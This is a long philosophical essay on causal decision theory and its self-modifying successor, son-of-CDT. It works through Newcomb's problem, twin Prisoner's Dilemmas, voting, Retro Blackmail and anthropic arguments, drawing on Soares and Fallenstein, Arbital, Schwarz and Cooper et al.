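The two examples have the same structure. At some time *t* the agent can choose how she will act from then on. She imagines adopting each policy in turn, recomputes everything that her adopting it would affect, holds the rest of the world fixed, and takes the policy with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that by CDT she should, for ever after, do whatever was best according to the causal counterfactuals drawn at *t*. In the notation of the earlier formulas, that comes to:

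$$\pi_t=\underset{\pi}{\mathrm{argmax}}\sum_j P\big(o_j \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Policy}_{\geq t}=\pi),\,x_t\big)\,U(o_j)$$

"Policy≥*t*" is the policy she follows from *t* onwards, and *x*ₜ is everything she has observed by then. When she later observes *x*, she does what π*ₜ*, the rule called son-of-CDT, assigns to *x*. An unmodified causal theorist would instead consider new counterfactuals at each decision, varying only her present act and its effects. Son-of-CDT resembles UDT in ranking whole policies, but its follower keeps what she had learned by *t* and evaluates each policy only by its causal effects.

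In Arbital's example, an agent gains the power to rewrite herself at 7am, and a predictor will set up Newcomb's problem at 9am using a scan of her brain. If the predictor takes the scan at 8am, it will show the rule she adopted at 7am, so she wants her later self to take only box B. If it took the scan at 6am, nothing she does at 7am can change the scan, so she wants her later self to take both boxes. The predictor is equally well informed in both cases, because it can foresee from the 6am scan how she will rewrite herself, and it expects the same 9am agent either way. The difference is whether the agent, at 7am, counts the prediction as an effect of what she is doing.

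She doesn't need a list of the problems she will meet. According to Arbital, her successor will follow logical decision theory about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about correlations formed before. Soares and Fallenstein similarly expect it to score highly in every Newcomblike problem that begins after the switch. Both descriptions slightly overstate how well it will do. Suppose that at 8am a stranger who has never heard of her happens to adopt the very rule she adopted at 7, and that at 10am the two of them play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The resemblance began after her switch, but her switch didn't cause it. When she chose her policy at 7, she had to hold the stranger's behaviour fixed, so the policy she chose has her defect, whereas a follower of FDT would cooperate.

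Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives a more accurate description, in which the successor acts as if it controls only things that correlate with its actions and are causally downstream of its creation. Timing matters only because causes come before their effects.

The same article adds that if the successor builds further agents, they will all treat the original switch as the special moment. This follows from the formula. If a follower of son-of-CDT later considered moving the boundary forward to the present, she would judge the change by the counterfactuals drawn at *t*. By that standard π*ₜ* is already the best policy, so she has nothing to gain by replacing it, as long as only her conduct affects the outcome. A causal theorist who switches at 7am should therefore not need to switch again at noon, but one who waits until noon will be too late to influence any scan made that morning.

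### Drifting targets and the price of commitment

An agent with constant preferences who always picks the best available action can still disagree with her later self. Soares and Fallenstein's explanation is that preferences alone don't determine which action is best. The agent also needs a way of constructing counterfactuals, that is, of filling in what would happen if she acted differently. They call the combination of preferences and a way of constructing counterfactuals an "optimization target". The causal theorist's preferences stay the same, but she constructs her counterfactuals from her current point in time, so her target changes as time passes.

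In the copying example, the program's target before the copying is its own payoff, on the supposition that changing its rule also changes the copy's move. Afterwards the target is the same payoff, on the supposition that the copy's move stays as it is. The program learns nothing surprising in between, and it knew beforehand that its target would change. Judging by its earlier target, it can see that its later self will competently pursue the wrong thing. By CDT it should prevent that, and if it stops the drift at *t*, the result is son-of-CDT. But this doesn't reverse any earlier drift, so whatever had passed out of the agent's causal reach by *t* stays out of her successor's target as well.

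Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Simon Burgess with explaining that a causal theorist will pay for the chance to precommit. Burgess's *The Newcomb problem* treats the prediction and the choice as two effects of a common cause, and divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor gets its information. In the first stage the agent can still influence what goes into box B, and Burgess thinks she should commit herself to taking only that box. In the second he thinks the evidence unequivocally supports taking both. His later paper, *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), compares this with the toxin puzzle, in which an eccentric will pay someone a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink a mild poison the next afternoon. The payment depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon the person has no reason to drink. Burgess concludes that one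 can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

A good predictor won't rely on an intention that she expects to drop, so she has reason to pay for a commitment. Like the theorist who hired a gunman, she would later pay to get free, but only up to $1,000. A commitment will therefore hold if breaking it costs her more than that. She could, for instance, sign an unbreakable contract to forfeit $1,001 if she takes both boxes. At the boxes, she would take B alone, because adding the second box would leave her $1 worse off. She would have the $900,000 expectation while still following CDT and respecting Don't Make Things Worse at every step.

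So in Newcomb's problem, at least, she can get what a one-boxer gets without changing her decision theory, provided that someone will enforce the contract and she knows which act to penalise. Changing her rule is the more general remedy, because it also covers problems she can't describe in advance. But unlike the contract, it doesn't give her a causal reason for the act when the time comes to perform it.

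### Building a pair of twins

The person who chooses the rule need not be the one who will follow it. Suppose a designer who accepts CDT is about to build two identical agents that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma above against each other, and she wants their combined payoff to be as high as possible. Because her program will cause both agents' choices, she should make them cooperate, for a total of 4, rather than defect, for a total of 2. Even if she could program them separately, making one cooperate and the other defect would give a total of only 3.

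A twin that reasoned causally and cared only about its own payoff would instead take the other's move as given and defect. The designer and the twins can agree about every fact and about what causes what, yet reach different answers, because the designer's one act produces both moves while a twin's act produces only its own. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that anyone writing the decision algorithm of an agent that will play against its perfect copy should not have it follow CDT.

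The designer is consistent. She uses CDT to decide what to build, and building cooperators causes the best outcome, so she never has to revise her criterion of rightness or replace her own decision procedure. A causal theorist who rewrites herself is first the designer and then the twin, and her advice to the twin looks like a rejection of her own theory only because the two are the same person.

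A designer could also keep the decision rule and change what the agents want, as Schwarz proposes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If each twin cares as much about the other's payoff as about its own, then cooperating raises the total it cares about by 1, whatever the other does, so two causal theorists will cooperate. Schwarz says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal theorist who cares what happens to others. This agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. His proposal gives the twins the benefits of cooperation and keeps CDT as the procedure. But it changes the agents' preferences, which an agent choosing a successor for herself would ordinarily want to keep.

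### Becoming whatever a predictor rewards

A predictor who rewards people for choosing alphabetically makes an odd rule worth adopting, and a predictor could do the same for a false belief. Suppose a predictor will examine a causal decision theorist tomorrow and pay her $1,000,000 if it finds that she believes the Danube flows through Madrid, and she can take a pill today that would give her this belief. She should take the pill for the same reason that she should adopt the one-boxing rule, even though the belief would still be false.

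CDT's recommendation of a successor is not by itself evidence that the successor's later choices are rational, just as the pill's usefulness is not evidence about rivers. The objection doesn't change the payoffs. By the causal theorist's own calculation, the one-boxing rule is still worth $799,000 more. The objection also doesn't settle whether a good theory should recommend its own replacement in cases less contrived than the pill.

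Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the pill case as unfair because its predictor rewards a belief, not conduct. But restricting the argument to conduct doesn't determine which conduct earns more. In Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's reversed case, the demon fills the opaque box for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. If the demon is also right 90% of the time, the expected values are as follows.

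| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | $900,000 | $101,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | $101,000 | $901,000 | $1,002,000 |

A causal theorist who expects to meet Newcomb's problem once and the Revenge once should stay as she is, because switching would leave her $1,000 worse off. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks everyone should bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, even people with no particular reason to expect Newcomb's problem. Schwarz replies that nobody can say whether this would leave people better off without knowing more about the world, since he finds the Revenge no more far-fetched than the original. An anonymous commenter on his post objected that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people constantly decide whether to trust each other by judging character,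 which resembles Newcomb's problem. If the commenter is right about the frequencies, a causal theorist has a good reason to switch early, but she would have to give it up if her beliefs about the people she will meet changed.

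## When the resemblance is older than the switch

A causal decision theorist gains from switching only where her choice of rule affects what someone else does. If a copy of her already exists when she switches, her new rule can't affect how it will act. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this by giving the program in their copying example two chances to rewrite itself. At time 1 it may change its rule. At time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 the program and its copy may each change their rule, and at time 4 they play the Prisoner's Dilemma for the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

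### A twin that already exists

Suppose the program let its first chance go by. At time 3 it considers adopting a rule of cooperating. Let *p* be the probability that its twin will cooperate. By causal reasoning *p* is the same whichever rule the program adopts, because the twin now runs separately:

$$\text{cooperate: } 2p + 0(1-p) = 2p \qquad\quad \text{defect: } 3p + 1(1-p) = 2p+1$$

Defecting is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so the program turns down the change. The twin does the same calculation and turns it down too, so each gets 1 when each could have had 2. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent following CDT will resist some attempts to improve how it makes decisions.

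Before the copying, the program had reason to become a cooperator if it expected the copy to match its move more than 75% of the time. At time 3, even a resemblance close enough to guarantee a match would make no difference, because the causal calculation uses *p*, which cancels out, rather than the chance of a match.

The program has no single act that changes both players. It would pay up to 1 to prevent someone from installing the cooperative rule in it alone, but it would also pay up to 1 to have the rule installed in both twins at once, since that would raise its payoff from 1 to 2. Soares and Fallenstein accept the causal answer that an outsider who can reprogram only one of two existing copies should make it defect. They object to the program treating itself as such an outsider would, because any reasoning that leads it to rewrite itself will lead its twin to do the same.

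Arbital takes this objection further. When several agents run the same algorithm, all but one of the outputs they might consider are logically impossible. If one has to imagine an impossibility, Arbital recommends imagining it consistently. Someone who supposes that 91 is prime should suppose that it is prime every time. By this standard, "I cooperate and my twin defects" is a badly formed supposition. A causal theorist can reply, as Arbital acknowledges, that she isn't supposing anything about algorithms. She imagines one body moving differently, and nothing in physics makes the other body follow.

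Both sides agree that the twins would do better if both cooperated, but they disagree about whether one twin, deciding at time 3, can do anything to bring that about.

### What counts as "after 7am"

Arbital describes son-of-CDT as following logical decision theory for correlations formed after a 7am switch and CDT for earlier ones. The agent therefore cooperates with a selfish clone made at 8am but defects against one made at 6am. Arbital adds that the 6am clone also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and uses it to adopt the same new rule. The two then play the game with identical decision procedures, but both defect because their resemblance predates the switch.

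The description works for clones but is ambiguous about predictions. Suppose a predictor scans the agent's brain at 6am, she switches at 7am, and the predictor uses the scan to make its prediction at 8am. When she switched, there was no prediction for her choice to correlate with. One could fairly say that the correlation formed at 8am, in which case, under the description, she takes only box B.

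But her own calculation at 7am favors the two-boxing rule, because nothing she does then will change the scan. She adopts that rule, and an accurate predictor will almost certainly foresee this and leave B empty.

A defender of the short description could date the correlation from 6am, when the information left the agent's head. That gives the right answer about the scan, but no way of dating the correlation works in general, because a switch can affect the behaviour of someone whose resemblance to the agent is much older than the switch.

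Suppose the agent and the twin made at 6am will be able to read each other's new programs at 8am. Arbital mentions a program, due to the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, that compares the other player's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Let *r* be the probability that the twin adopts this program at 7am, and suppose that the twin otherwise defects. If the agent adopts the program, she gets 2 if the twin has adopted it too and 1 if it hasn't, for an expected payoff of 1 + *r*. If she adopts a rule of always defecting, her code won't match Tennenholtz's program, so the twin will defect either way and she will get 1. Unless she is sure that the twin won't adopt the program, she has a purely causal reason to adopt it herself. The twin has the same reason, and they end up cooperating even though the copying happened before either switched.

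This works because the twin looks at her new rule and responds to it, so her switch causes the twin's move even though it doesn't cause the resemblance between them. The table compares four cases for an agent who switches at 7am.

| Case | When the resemblance arises | Does her switch affect what the other party does? | What her successor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predictor scans her at 8am | After the switch | Yes | Takes B alone |
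| A predictor scans her at 6am and predicts at 8am | Disputable | No | Takes both boxes |
| A twin made at 6am never sees her new rule | Before the switch | No | Defects |
| A twin made at 6am reads her new rule at 8am | Before the switch | Yes | Cooperates if the rules match |

The successor behaves as described in the third column, not the second. She cannot affect anything that happened before 7am, and many later events are also outside her control.

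### A voter who switches at twenty

The same ambiguity about timing led to a disagreement over voting. On a causal analysis, one person's vote almost never changes the result. In Arbital's example, Kang has 50,220 votes and Kodos has 50,833, so Kang would still lose with one more vote. Oddly, the analysis also implies that if Kang wins by 8,001 votes to 8,000, each of his supporters can claim to have decided the election single-handed, because Kodos would have won if that person had switched, but if Kang wins by 8,003 to 8,000, none of them can. Arbital counts elections as Newcomblike problems because many people decide whether to vote by reasoning in similar ways.

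In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), invited questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. In the discussion, an advocate of FDT imagined a group of updateless voters who can get what they want if they all turn out. A woman who started as a causal theorist and switched to son-of-CDT on her twentieth birthday is deciding whether to join them. According to the advocate, she will take account of her resemblance to the others as far as it comes from events after her birthday, such as a summer they spent together during which their views on voting converged. She will ignore any resemblance that comes from the summer before her birthday, from growing up together with the same teachers, or from belonging to the same species.

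A commenter who leaned towards CDT replied that she would ignore the later convergence too, because changing only herself to respond to such correlations wouldn't cause a better result. If she is right, her rule is less strange than the advocate made it sound, since it treats the two summers the same way.

Both descriptions leave out how the friends came to agree. Suppose there are ten voters, including her, and winning requires all ten votes. Winning is worth 5 to her, and staying at home to watch a film is worth 1. Some of the other nine will imitate whatever she does as a result of her switch, while each of the rest will vote with probability 0.5, independently of her and of each other. If *k* of the nine are independent, a rule of voting is worth 5 × 0.5ᵏ to her.

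| How many of the nine imitate her | Value of a rule of voting | Value of a rule of staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

With nine imitators, she adopts a rule of voting. With five, the other four all vote only one time in sixteen, so voting is worth 5/16 and she stays at home. At these odds, she needs at least seven imitators to adopt the rule.

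The commenter is right that convergence by itself gives her no reason to vote. If the same book persuaded her and her friends that summer, her switch had no influence on what they concluded. The same is true of friends who persuaded her. But if some of them got their views from her, and those views depended on the rule she had adopted at twenty, then her switch does affect their votes and she will count them. The advocate is therefore right that some correlations formed after her birthday matter to her, but only those with people she influenced that summer.

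Her decision also depends on how likely the independent voters are to turn out. With five imitators and four independent voters, voting is worthwhile if each independent voter has more than about a 0.67 chance of voting. If she were confident that her old schoolmates would all turn out, she would join them for ordinary causal reasons, without supposing that their votes vary with hers. Everyone voting and everyone staying at home are both stable arrangements among causal theorists. The example is therefore less damaging than the twin case, where defecting is better whatever the other player does.

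A small change to the election makes it resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each of the ten votes adds one tenth to the chance of winning. Her own vote is then worth 0.5 to her, but voting means missing a film worth 1, so with no imitators she does better by staying at home, whatever the others do. With two imitators, her rule determines three votes, which are together worth 1.5 to her, so she votes. Suppose instead that all ten grew up together, think alike, and adopted son-of-CDT on their twentieth birthdays without influencing one another. They all stay at home and get 1 each. Ten followers of FDT who regarded their decisions as one calculation would all vote and get 5 each.

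The figure of 5 assumes that all ten are doing the same calculation. That is reasonable for identical programs but a strong assumption for schoolmates, who still differ in temperament, mood and how much they like films. Working out the actual loss requires knowing how far each schoolmate's vote would vary with hers, and FDT doesn't yet have a general method for determining that. The ten who switched at twenty could each lose anywhere from nothing to 4.

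### The argument from inelegance

The FDT advocate in the discussion under Shlegeris's post also objected that CDT is a tidy theory, but the rule it recommends looks like a combination of two others, divided at whatever moment the agent happened to switch. The advocate saw no principle behind the dividing point and called it an artefact of having started from CDT. On this view, the rule's ugliness counts against CDT separately from CDT's failure to endorse itself.

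A causal theorist who is about to switch has a principled reason to treat scans taken before the switch differently from scans taken after it. She counts what her switch will affect and ignores what it won't, as she does with every other decision. The different treatment is harder to justify once she has switched. Suppose that at noon she faces two opaque boxes, each offered with an extra $1,000. One was filled on the basis of a scan taken at 6am, before she switched, and the other on the basis of a scan taken at 8am, after she switched. Nothing she does at noon can affect the contents of either box. According to CDT, applied at noon, she should take the extra $1,000 in both cases, and according to FDT she should leave it in both. According to son-of-CDT, she should take it in the 6am case and leave it in the 8am case, but neither CDT nor FDT provides a reason at noon to treat the two cases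 differently.

This oddity lasts for the rest of the agent's life. For example, two sisters who are both causal theorists might switch to the successor theory a year apart, one at twenty and the other at twenty-one. A predictor scans them both when they are twenty and a half and offers them Newcomb's problem when they are thirty. The sister who switched before the scan takes one box and the other takes both, although by then they want the same things and have the same information about the predictor.

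A causal theorist can accept this and reply that every commitment begins at a particular time. Someone who promised in March to help a friend move house in June has a reason to turn up that a neighbour who made no promise lacks, even if they feel the same about the friend and the work. If son-of-CDT is a standing commitment, we should expect it to have a starting date too. On this view, the sisters differ only because they committed themselves at different times.

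The commenter who leaned towards CDT gave the more general answer that the beauty or ugliness of a decision procedure has little bearing on whether the criterion that recommends it is correct. Utilitarianism's criterion, for example, can be stated in one sentence, yet a utilitarian government might conclude that the happiest society needs a tax code of several thousand pages. Few people would count the length of that code as evidence that utilitarianism is false.

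This answer only partly addresses Arbital's version of the complaint, because that version concerns the whole theory and not just the procedure. Someone who accepts CDT has to study both rational decision and the complicated, supposedly irrational algorithm that a rational agent would force her future self to run. Someone who accepts logical decision theory has only one subject to study, because she thinks it rational to choose today in the same way she would want to choose tomorrow. Other things being equal, a theory that covers both with one principle is preferable.

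But CDT doesn't need an extra principle to choose an agent's successor either. The successor follows from applying the causal criterion once, to the choice of a policy. Its behaviour seems pieced together when described case by case, but a simple criterion can produce behaviour that takes a long time to describe. Arbital's comparison with a theory of evidence that makes an exception for one trusted colleague would be apt if causal theorists proposed son-of-CDT as their account of rational choice, but they propose it only as a theory worth switching to.

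Arbital counts simplicity in favour of logical decision theory because the theory's followers also end up richer over a wider range of problems. If they regularly ended up poorer than causal theorists, the simplicity of their principle would be unimpressive, just as a neat equilateral triangle on a map doesn't make it the best map of a city. The argument therefore depends largely on the payoffs, and the case from inelegance alone is weak. At most it gives someone already undecided a slight reason to prefer the theory with one subject.

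A rule's elegance doesn't determine its payoffs. Consider a rule that follows CDT on Tuesdays and FDT on every other day, in a world where no one deals with predictors or twins on Tuesdays. The rule is ugly, but its followers lose nothing by it. "Always defect against your twin" is a simple rule, yet twins who follow it get 1 each when they could have had 2. Son-of-CDT's followers lose out against old twins because they hold the twin's move fixed, and they would lose just as much if the rule could be stated elegantly.

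It isn't obvious whether the causal theorist's rule is to blame for this loss, and she and an advocate of FDT can disagree about that while agreeing on every payoff. By her reckoning when she switched, she avoided a loss, because becoming a cooperator would have left her 1 worse off against a twin whose move she couldn't influence. She will say she was unlucky to be copied before she could switch. The advocate of FDT will answer that luck had little to do with it, because two followers of FDT in the same position would have had 2 each.

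She cannot always avoid the problem by switching sooner, either. The program in the copying example could have acted at time 1, and the voter could have switched at ten instead of twenty, which would have covered another decade of friendships. But no agent can switch before it exists. If two agents are alike because they were built from the same plans or born into the same species, the likeness predates any switch either could make, and only a designer still drawing up the plans could choose for both.

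The complexity of son-of-CDT can reduce what its followers earn, because it has them treat old twins and new ones differently. Suppose an agent can't tell which twins are which, so she must adopt a single rule for every twin she meets. Cooperating gains her 1 in each game against a twin that will inherit her rule, because both will get 2 instead of 1. By causal reckoning, it loses her 1 in each game against a twin that already exists. She will therefore become a cooperator if she expects to meet more new twins than old ones. An old twin who has the same expectations and also can't tell twins apart will become a cooperator too. When the two of them meet, they will get 2 each, instead of the 1 each they would get if both could check when the copying took place.

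## Blackmail by someone who holds the original source code

A causal decision theorist who meets an old twin misses out on the gains from cooperation, but someone who deliberately keeps an old copy of her can do more damage. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with an AI system's original source code can set up a Newcomblike problem that began before the system could switch. They show how a blackmailer could profit from this, starting with an easier case in which switching works.

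### A threat that depends on a prediction

In Counterfactual Blackmail, an AI agent has made a fortune on the stock market. An honest researcher gets hold of its source code and can use it to predict the agent's behavior perfectly. She has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once she deploys it, the virus stays dormant for a day, then activates unless the agent has paid $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse, so she will deploy the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

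If the agent follows CDT and the demand arrives, it pays, because the virus is already in place and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. She would have left alone an agent that would refuse, since deploying the virus would have gained her nothing and cost her $150 million. Schwarz defends paying in a similar blackmail case, arguing that once someone is blackmailing you, not being blackmailed is no longer one of your options.

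A causal theorist can agree with him and still wish to be an agent that refuses. If the agent learns today that the researcher will steal whatever code it is running tomorrow, adopting a rule of refusal now will cause her to see that it refuses and leave it alone. By causal reasoning, the change is therefore worth the whole $100 million ransom. A causal theorist building an agent to face this researcher would make it refuse for the same reason.

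### The patch that the agent turns down

In Retro Blackmail, the virus, the losses and the demand are as before, but the researcher works from the agent's *original* code. After she obtains it, and before she decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent can modify itself. The agent knows the whole situation. The researcher knows the agent can modify itself, so she has to predict from the original code whether it will do so and what it will do afterwards. One available modification, the patch, would make the agent refuse all such demands.

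An agent that would install the patch is safe, because the researcher can tell from the original code that it would do so and then refuse to pay. Yet CDT advises against installing it. The researcher's prediction rests on a model of how the original program would behave, and nothing the agent does now can affect that model. If the model installs the patch, the researcher makes no threat, and the agent's own choice about the patch makes no difference. If the model declines the patch, the threat is coming anyway, and the agent will do better if it is still able to pay. In millions of dollars, the results are:

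| | Model installs the patch | Model declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | 0 | −150 |
| Agent declines the patch | 0 | −100 |

Let *q* be the probability that the model declines. By causal reasoning *q* is the same whatever the agent does:

$$EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{install})=-150q \qquad\quad EU_{\mathrm{CDT}}(\text{decline})=-100q$$

Installing the patch therefore costs the agent $50*q* million in expectation and can never help it. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent might even pay to avoid the patch, with the amount depending on *q*. They say *q* could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million. An agent that is sure the threat is coming expects to lose $150 million if it has the patch. If it spends $49 million to keep the patch out and then pays the ransom, it loses $149 million, which is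 $1 million less. It would pay $49 million to avoid the patch whenever *q* was above 0.98. An agent that was always going to install the patch loses nothing.

The belief that *q* is 0 is consistent too. An agent that is certain its model will install the patch is indifferent about installing it, so both may as well install it. But this good outcome requires certainty. If the agent thinks there is even one chance in a million that the model will decline, both have a reason to decline.

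Soares and Fallenstein object, as they did in the case of the twins, that the model will reach the same conclusion the agent reaches now. If the agent installs the patch, the model does too, and the blackmailer makes no threat. If the agent declines, so does the model, and the agent loses $100 million. On this view only two cells of the table are possible, and the agent does better in the one with the patch.

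Unlike the twins, who met by bad luck, the researcher chose her victim. If causal theorists reliably decline the patch, people like her have an incentive to look for the theorists' original code.

### Why choosing a whole policy is not enough

The version of the code that the researcher reads matters more than the date of the theft. Suppose the agent considers the patch at noon.

| Code the researcher reads | Does the patch affect her prediction? | What CDT advises at noon |
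|---|---|---|
| The current code, which she steals at 1pm | Yes | Install the patch |
| The original code, which she stole at 11am | No | Decline |
| The original code, which she will steal from an archive at 1pm | No | Decline |

In the third case, the agent has the chance to accept the patch before the researcher steals its original code. Soares and Fallenstein confirm that their agent would decline even then, because its original code is part of a past that it can't affect from the moment it comes into existence.

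Having the agent choose policies instead of individual acts fixes this in ordinary Counterfactual Blackmail. The best policy is to refuse on seeing the virus, so that is what the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can only improve on choosing acts in the light of one's observations. An agent that chooses policies can always pick the policy of doing what an agent that chooses acts would do, but the reverse isn't true.

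In Retro Blackmail, an agent that compares the policies "always pay" and "always refuse" can still choose wrongly. Its choice of policy has no effect on the original code, so by causal reasoning the chance of a threat is *q* under both. As before, refusing is worth −150*q* and paying −100*q*. Son-of-CDT ranks policies this way, so it also pays.

The agent would favor refusal only if it supposed, as a functional decision theorist does, that the model's policy changes along with its own. Soares and Fallenstein describe this as the second of the two ideas behind UDT. The first is to choose whole policies.

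### What the problem takes for granted

The researcher has to predict whether the agent will install the patch. If she didn't know the agent could patch itself and saw only that the original program would pay, she would deploy the virus whatever the agent did later. Installing the patch would then raise the agent's loss from $100 million to $150 million. The same is true if an engineer installs the patch without consulting the agent and the researcher couldn't foresee it, so a causal theorist is right to pay to stop that engineer. The dispute is over the case in which the agent makes the decision itself and the researcher has modeled that decision.

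Agents who refuse to pay can do better on average even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. Suppose she is right with probability *a* about agents of either kind, and threatens whenever she expects payment. Agents who refuse lose $150 million when she is wrong about them, an average loss of $150(1 − *a*) million. Agents who pay lose $100 million when she is right about them, an average loss of $100*a* million. Refusers do better if *a* is above 0.6. The causal theorist accepts these averages but denies that they are relevant to her choice, because installing the patch now won't change how the researcher classifies her.

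The researcher must also be willing to back down. She deploys the virus only because she expects payment, and even if she didn't mind risk, she would need to be more than 60% confident of it, since she gains $100 million if the agent pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. If she had bound herself to deploy the virus against everyone, refusing would only make things worse. She might do this hoping that agents who learn of it will give in, while agents might bind themselves to refuse, hoping that she learns of that first. A contributor to the online discussion *Is CDT with precommitment enough* warns that such races to commit can be ruinous. Soares and Fallenstein's example avoids the race by stipulating a cautious blackmailer who moves only after predicting what her victim will do.

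Finally, the causal argument for declining the patch assumes that the agent knows it is the real agent, not the researcher's model. The main causal reply to the problem drops this assumption. A simpler proposal keeps it but changes the date from which the agent reasons.

### Acting as if one had committed earlier

The online post *Why isn't the following decision theory optimal* introduced the proposal under the provisional name Nameless Decision Theory. Under the first version, an agent should do whatever a causal decision theorist would have wished to commit to if he had known he would be in the agent's present situation. This was meant to give the agent the benefit of every useful commitment without having to make any beforehand.

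A commenter noticed that this version gives in to blackmail, because someone who knows he will face a demand does best to commit to paying it. The author therefore revised the rule so that the imaginary causal theorist considers the present situation only as a possibility, and takes into account that his commitment affects how likely it is. In Counterfactual Blackmail, he would then commit to refusing, because that makes the demand unlikely.

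The author believed that the revised rule also solves Retro Blackmail, because its followers behave as if they had committed before the researcher got the code. A commenter replied that this date isn't early enough. Just before the theft, a causal theorist still wouldn't want to commit to refusing, because the researcher will read a version of the code written before the commitment. The imaginary commitment has to come before anyone wrote the original program, so that it could have influenced the program. The author accepted an even earlier date and suggested asking what a causal theorist would have committed to before the beginning of the universe.

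Even that proposal doesn't cover every case. The commenter imagined two alien species that build AI systems too far apart for any signal to pass between them. The systems eventually meet and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they happen to reason alike, their choices match, but no earlier event caused the match, so a commitment by one system at any date would not have affected the other. The author disagreed with the commenter about the right answer and thought the systems should defect unless they could inspect each other's code and find it identical. The case therefore refutes the proposal only for people who already think the systems should cooperate. The author also asked whether anyone had worked out how much weight to give the connection between similar but not identical agents, and the commenter said nobody had.

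Moving the date back also has a drawback. Another commenter pointed out that a person about to be copied would commit both copies to treating each other's interests as equal to their own. If she acts on the commitments she would have made yesterday, she can put herself ahead of a copy made two days ago but not ahead of one made this morning. If the date is so early that she doesn't yet know who she will be, she acts as if she cares equally about everyone. The rule was supposed to make her better at getting what she wants, but it now determines which goals she acts on.

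A pure causal theorist wouldn't adopt Nameless Decision Theory, because acting as though she had made a commitment before someone wrote her code doesn't change the code. If the researcher already has the code, she would refuse under the new rule, which would cost her the same 50*q* million as the patch. The author conceded this but replied that real people aren't pure causal theorists, so they can adopt the rule and profit from it. That may be so, but then the rule is a rival to CDT rather than a successor that a causal theorist would choose. One commenter called the rule an informal version of UDT.

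### An agent that might be the simulation

Some causal theorists think the agent can do well without a new decision rule if it is suitably unsure where it is. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) applies an early version of this argument to Newcomb's problem. Neal writes that the only plausible way to predict people very accurately is to measure their brains and simulate their thinking. On a functionalist view, which holds that anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, the simulation is conscious and cannot tell that it isn't the real person. If you might be the simulation, your choice might cause the predictor to put the million in the box.

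*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates the expected gain from taking one box. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser. If you are the simulation, taking one box gains the real chooser $1,000,000. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. The average gain is $499,500, and the calculation uses only the causal effects of your choice. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that you are the simulation is greater than about 1 in 1,000.

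They ask how far this reasoning extends beyond exact simulations. In their model, the agent's policy gives a probability for each available action. Other parts of the world, which they call dependants, act with probabilities that are functions of that policy. A dependant could be a predictor, or a twin who thinks somewhat like the agent. The *ex ante* value of a policy is the expected utility of the whole problem given that the agent follows it.

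An agent in the middle of the problem doesn't evaluate whole policies. It divides its credence among the decision points where it might be. For each one, it asks what would happen if it acted differently there and the other instances carried on as expected. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it finds no action that does better by this reckoning. The agent also needs a rule for dividing its credence, and the basic one is Generalised Thirding:

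$$P(s\mid\pi)=\frac{E[\#(s)\mid\pi]}{\sum_{s'}E[\#(s')\mid\pi]}$$

Here #(*s*) is the number of times that decision point *s* occurs, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow. The agent's credence that it is at *s* is the expected number of instances at *s* divided by the expected total number of instances. If a predictor always runs one simulation of the agent, the agent has a credence of one half that it is in the simulation.

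Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, when every dependant is an exact copy of the agent, any policy with the highest *ex ante* value is ratifiable under this rule. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to other dependants. If a dependant acts as though it sampled the agent's choice several times and responded to the samples, one can redescribe it as a set of simulations and apply the 1997 theorem. This is possible only when the function linking the agent's policy to the dependant's is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. If the function is merely continuous, ever larger sets of simulations approximate it, and some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the policies with the highest *ex ante* value.

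Their most general rule, Generalised Generalised Thirding, does not require simulations. The more strongly a dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that dependant. The agent also expects its action there to go through a suitable transformation. If the dependence is differentiable, a policy is ratifiable under this rule exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its *ex ante* value. The best policy always meets this condition.

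Other policies can be ratifiable too. In one example, a prisoner faces a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin who decides twice, with no memory of the first decision. Each of the twin's decisions works like a vote among three simulations of the prisoner, whose result the twin follows five times out of six. Three policies are ratifiable for the prisoner: always defecting, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36. The second is the best policy available to her and the third is the worst.

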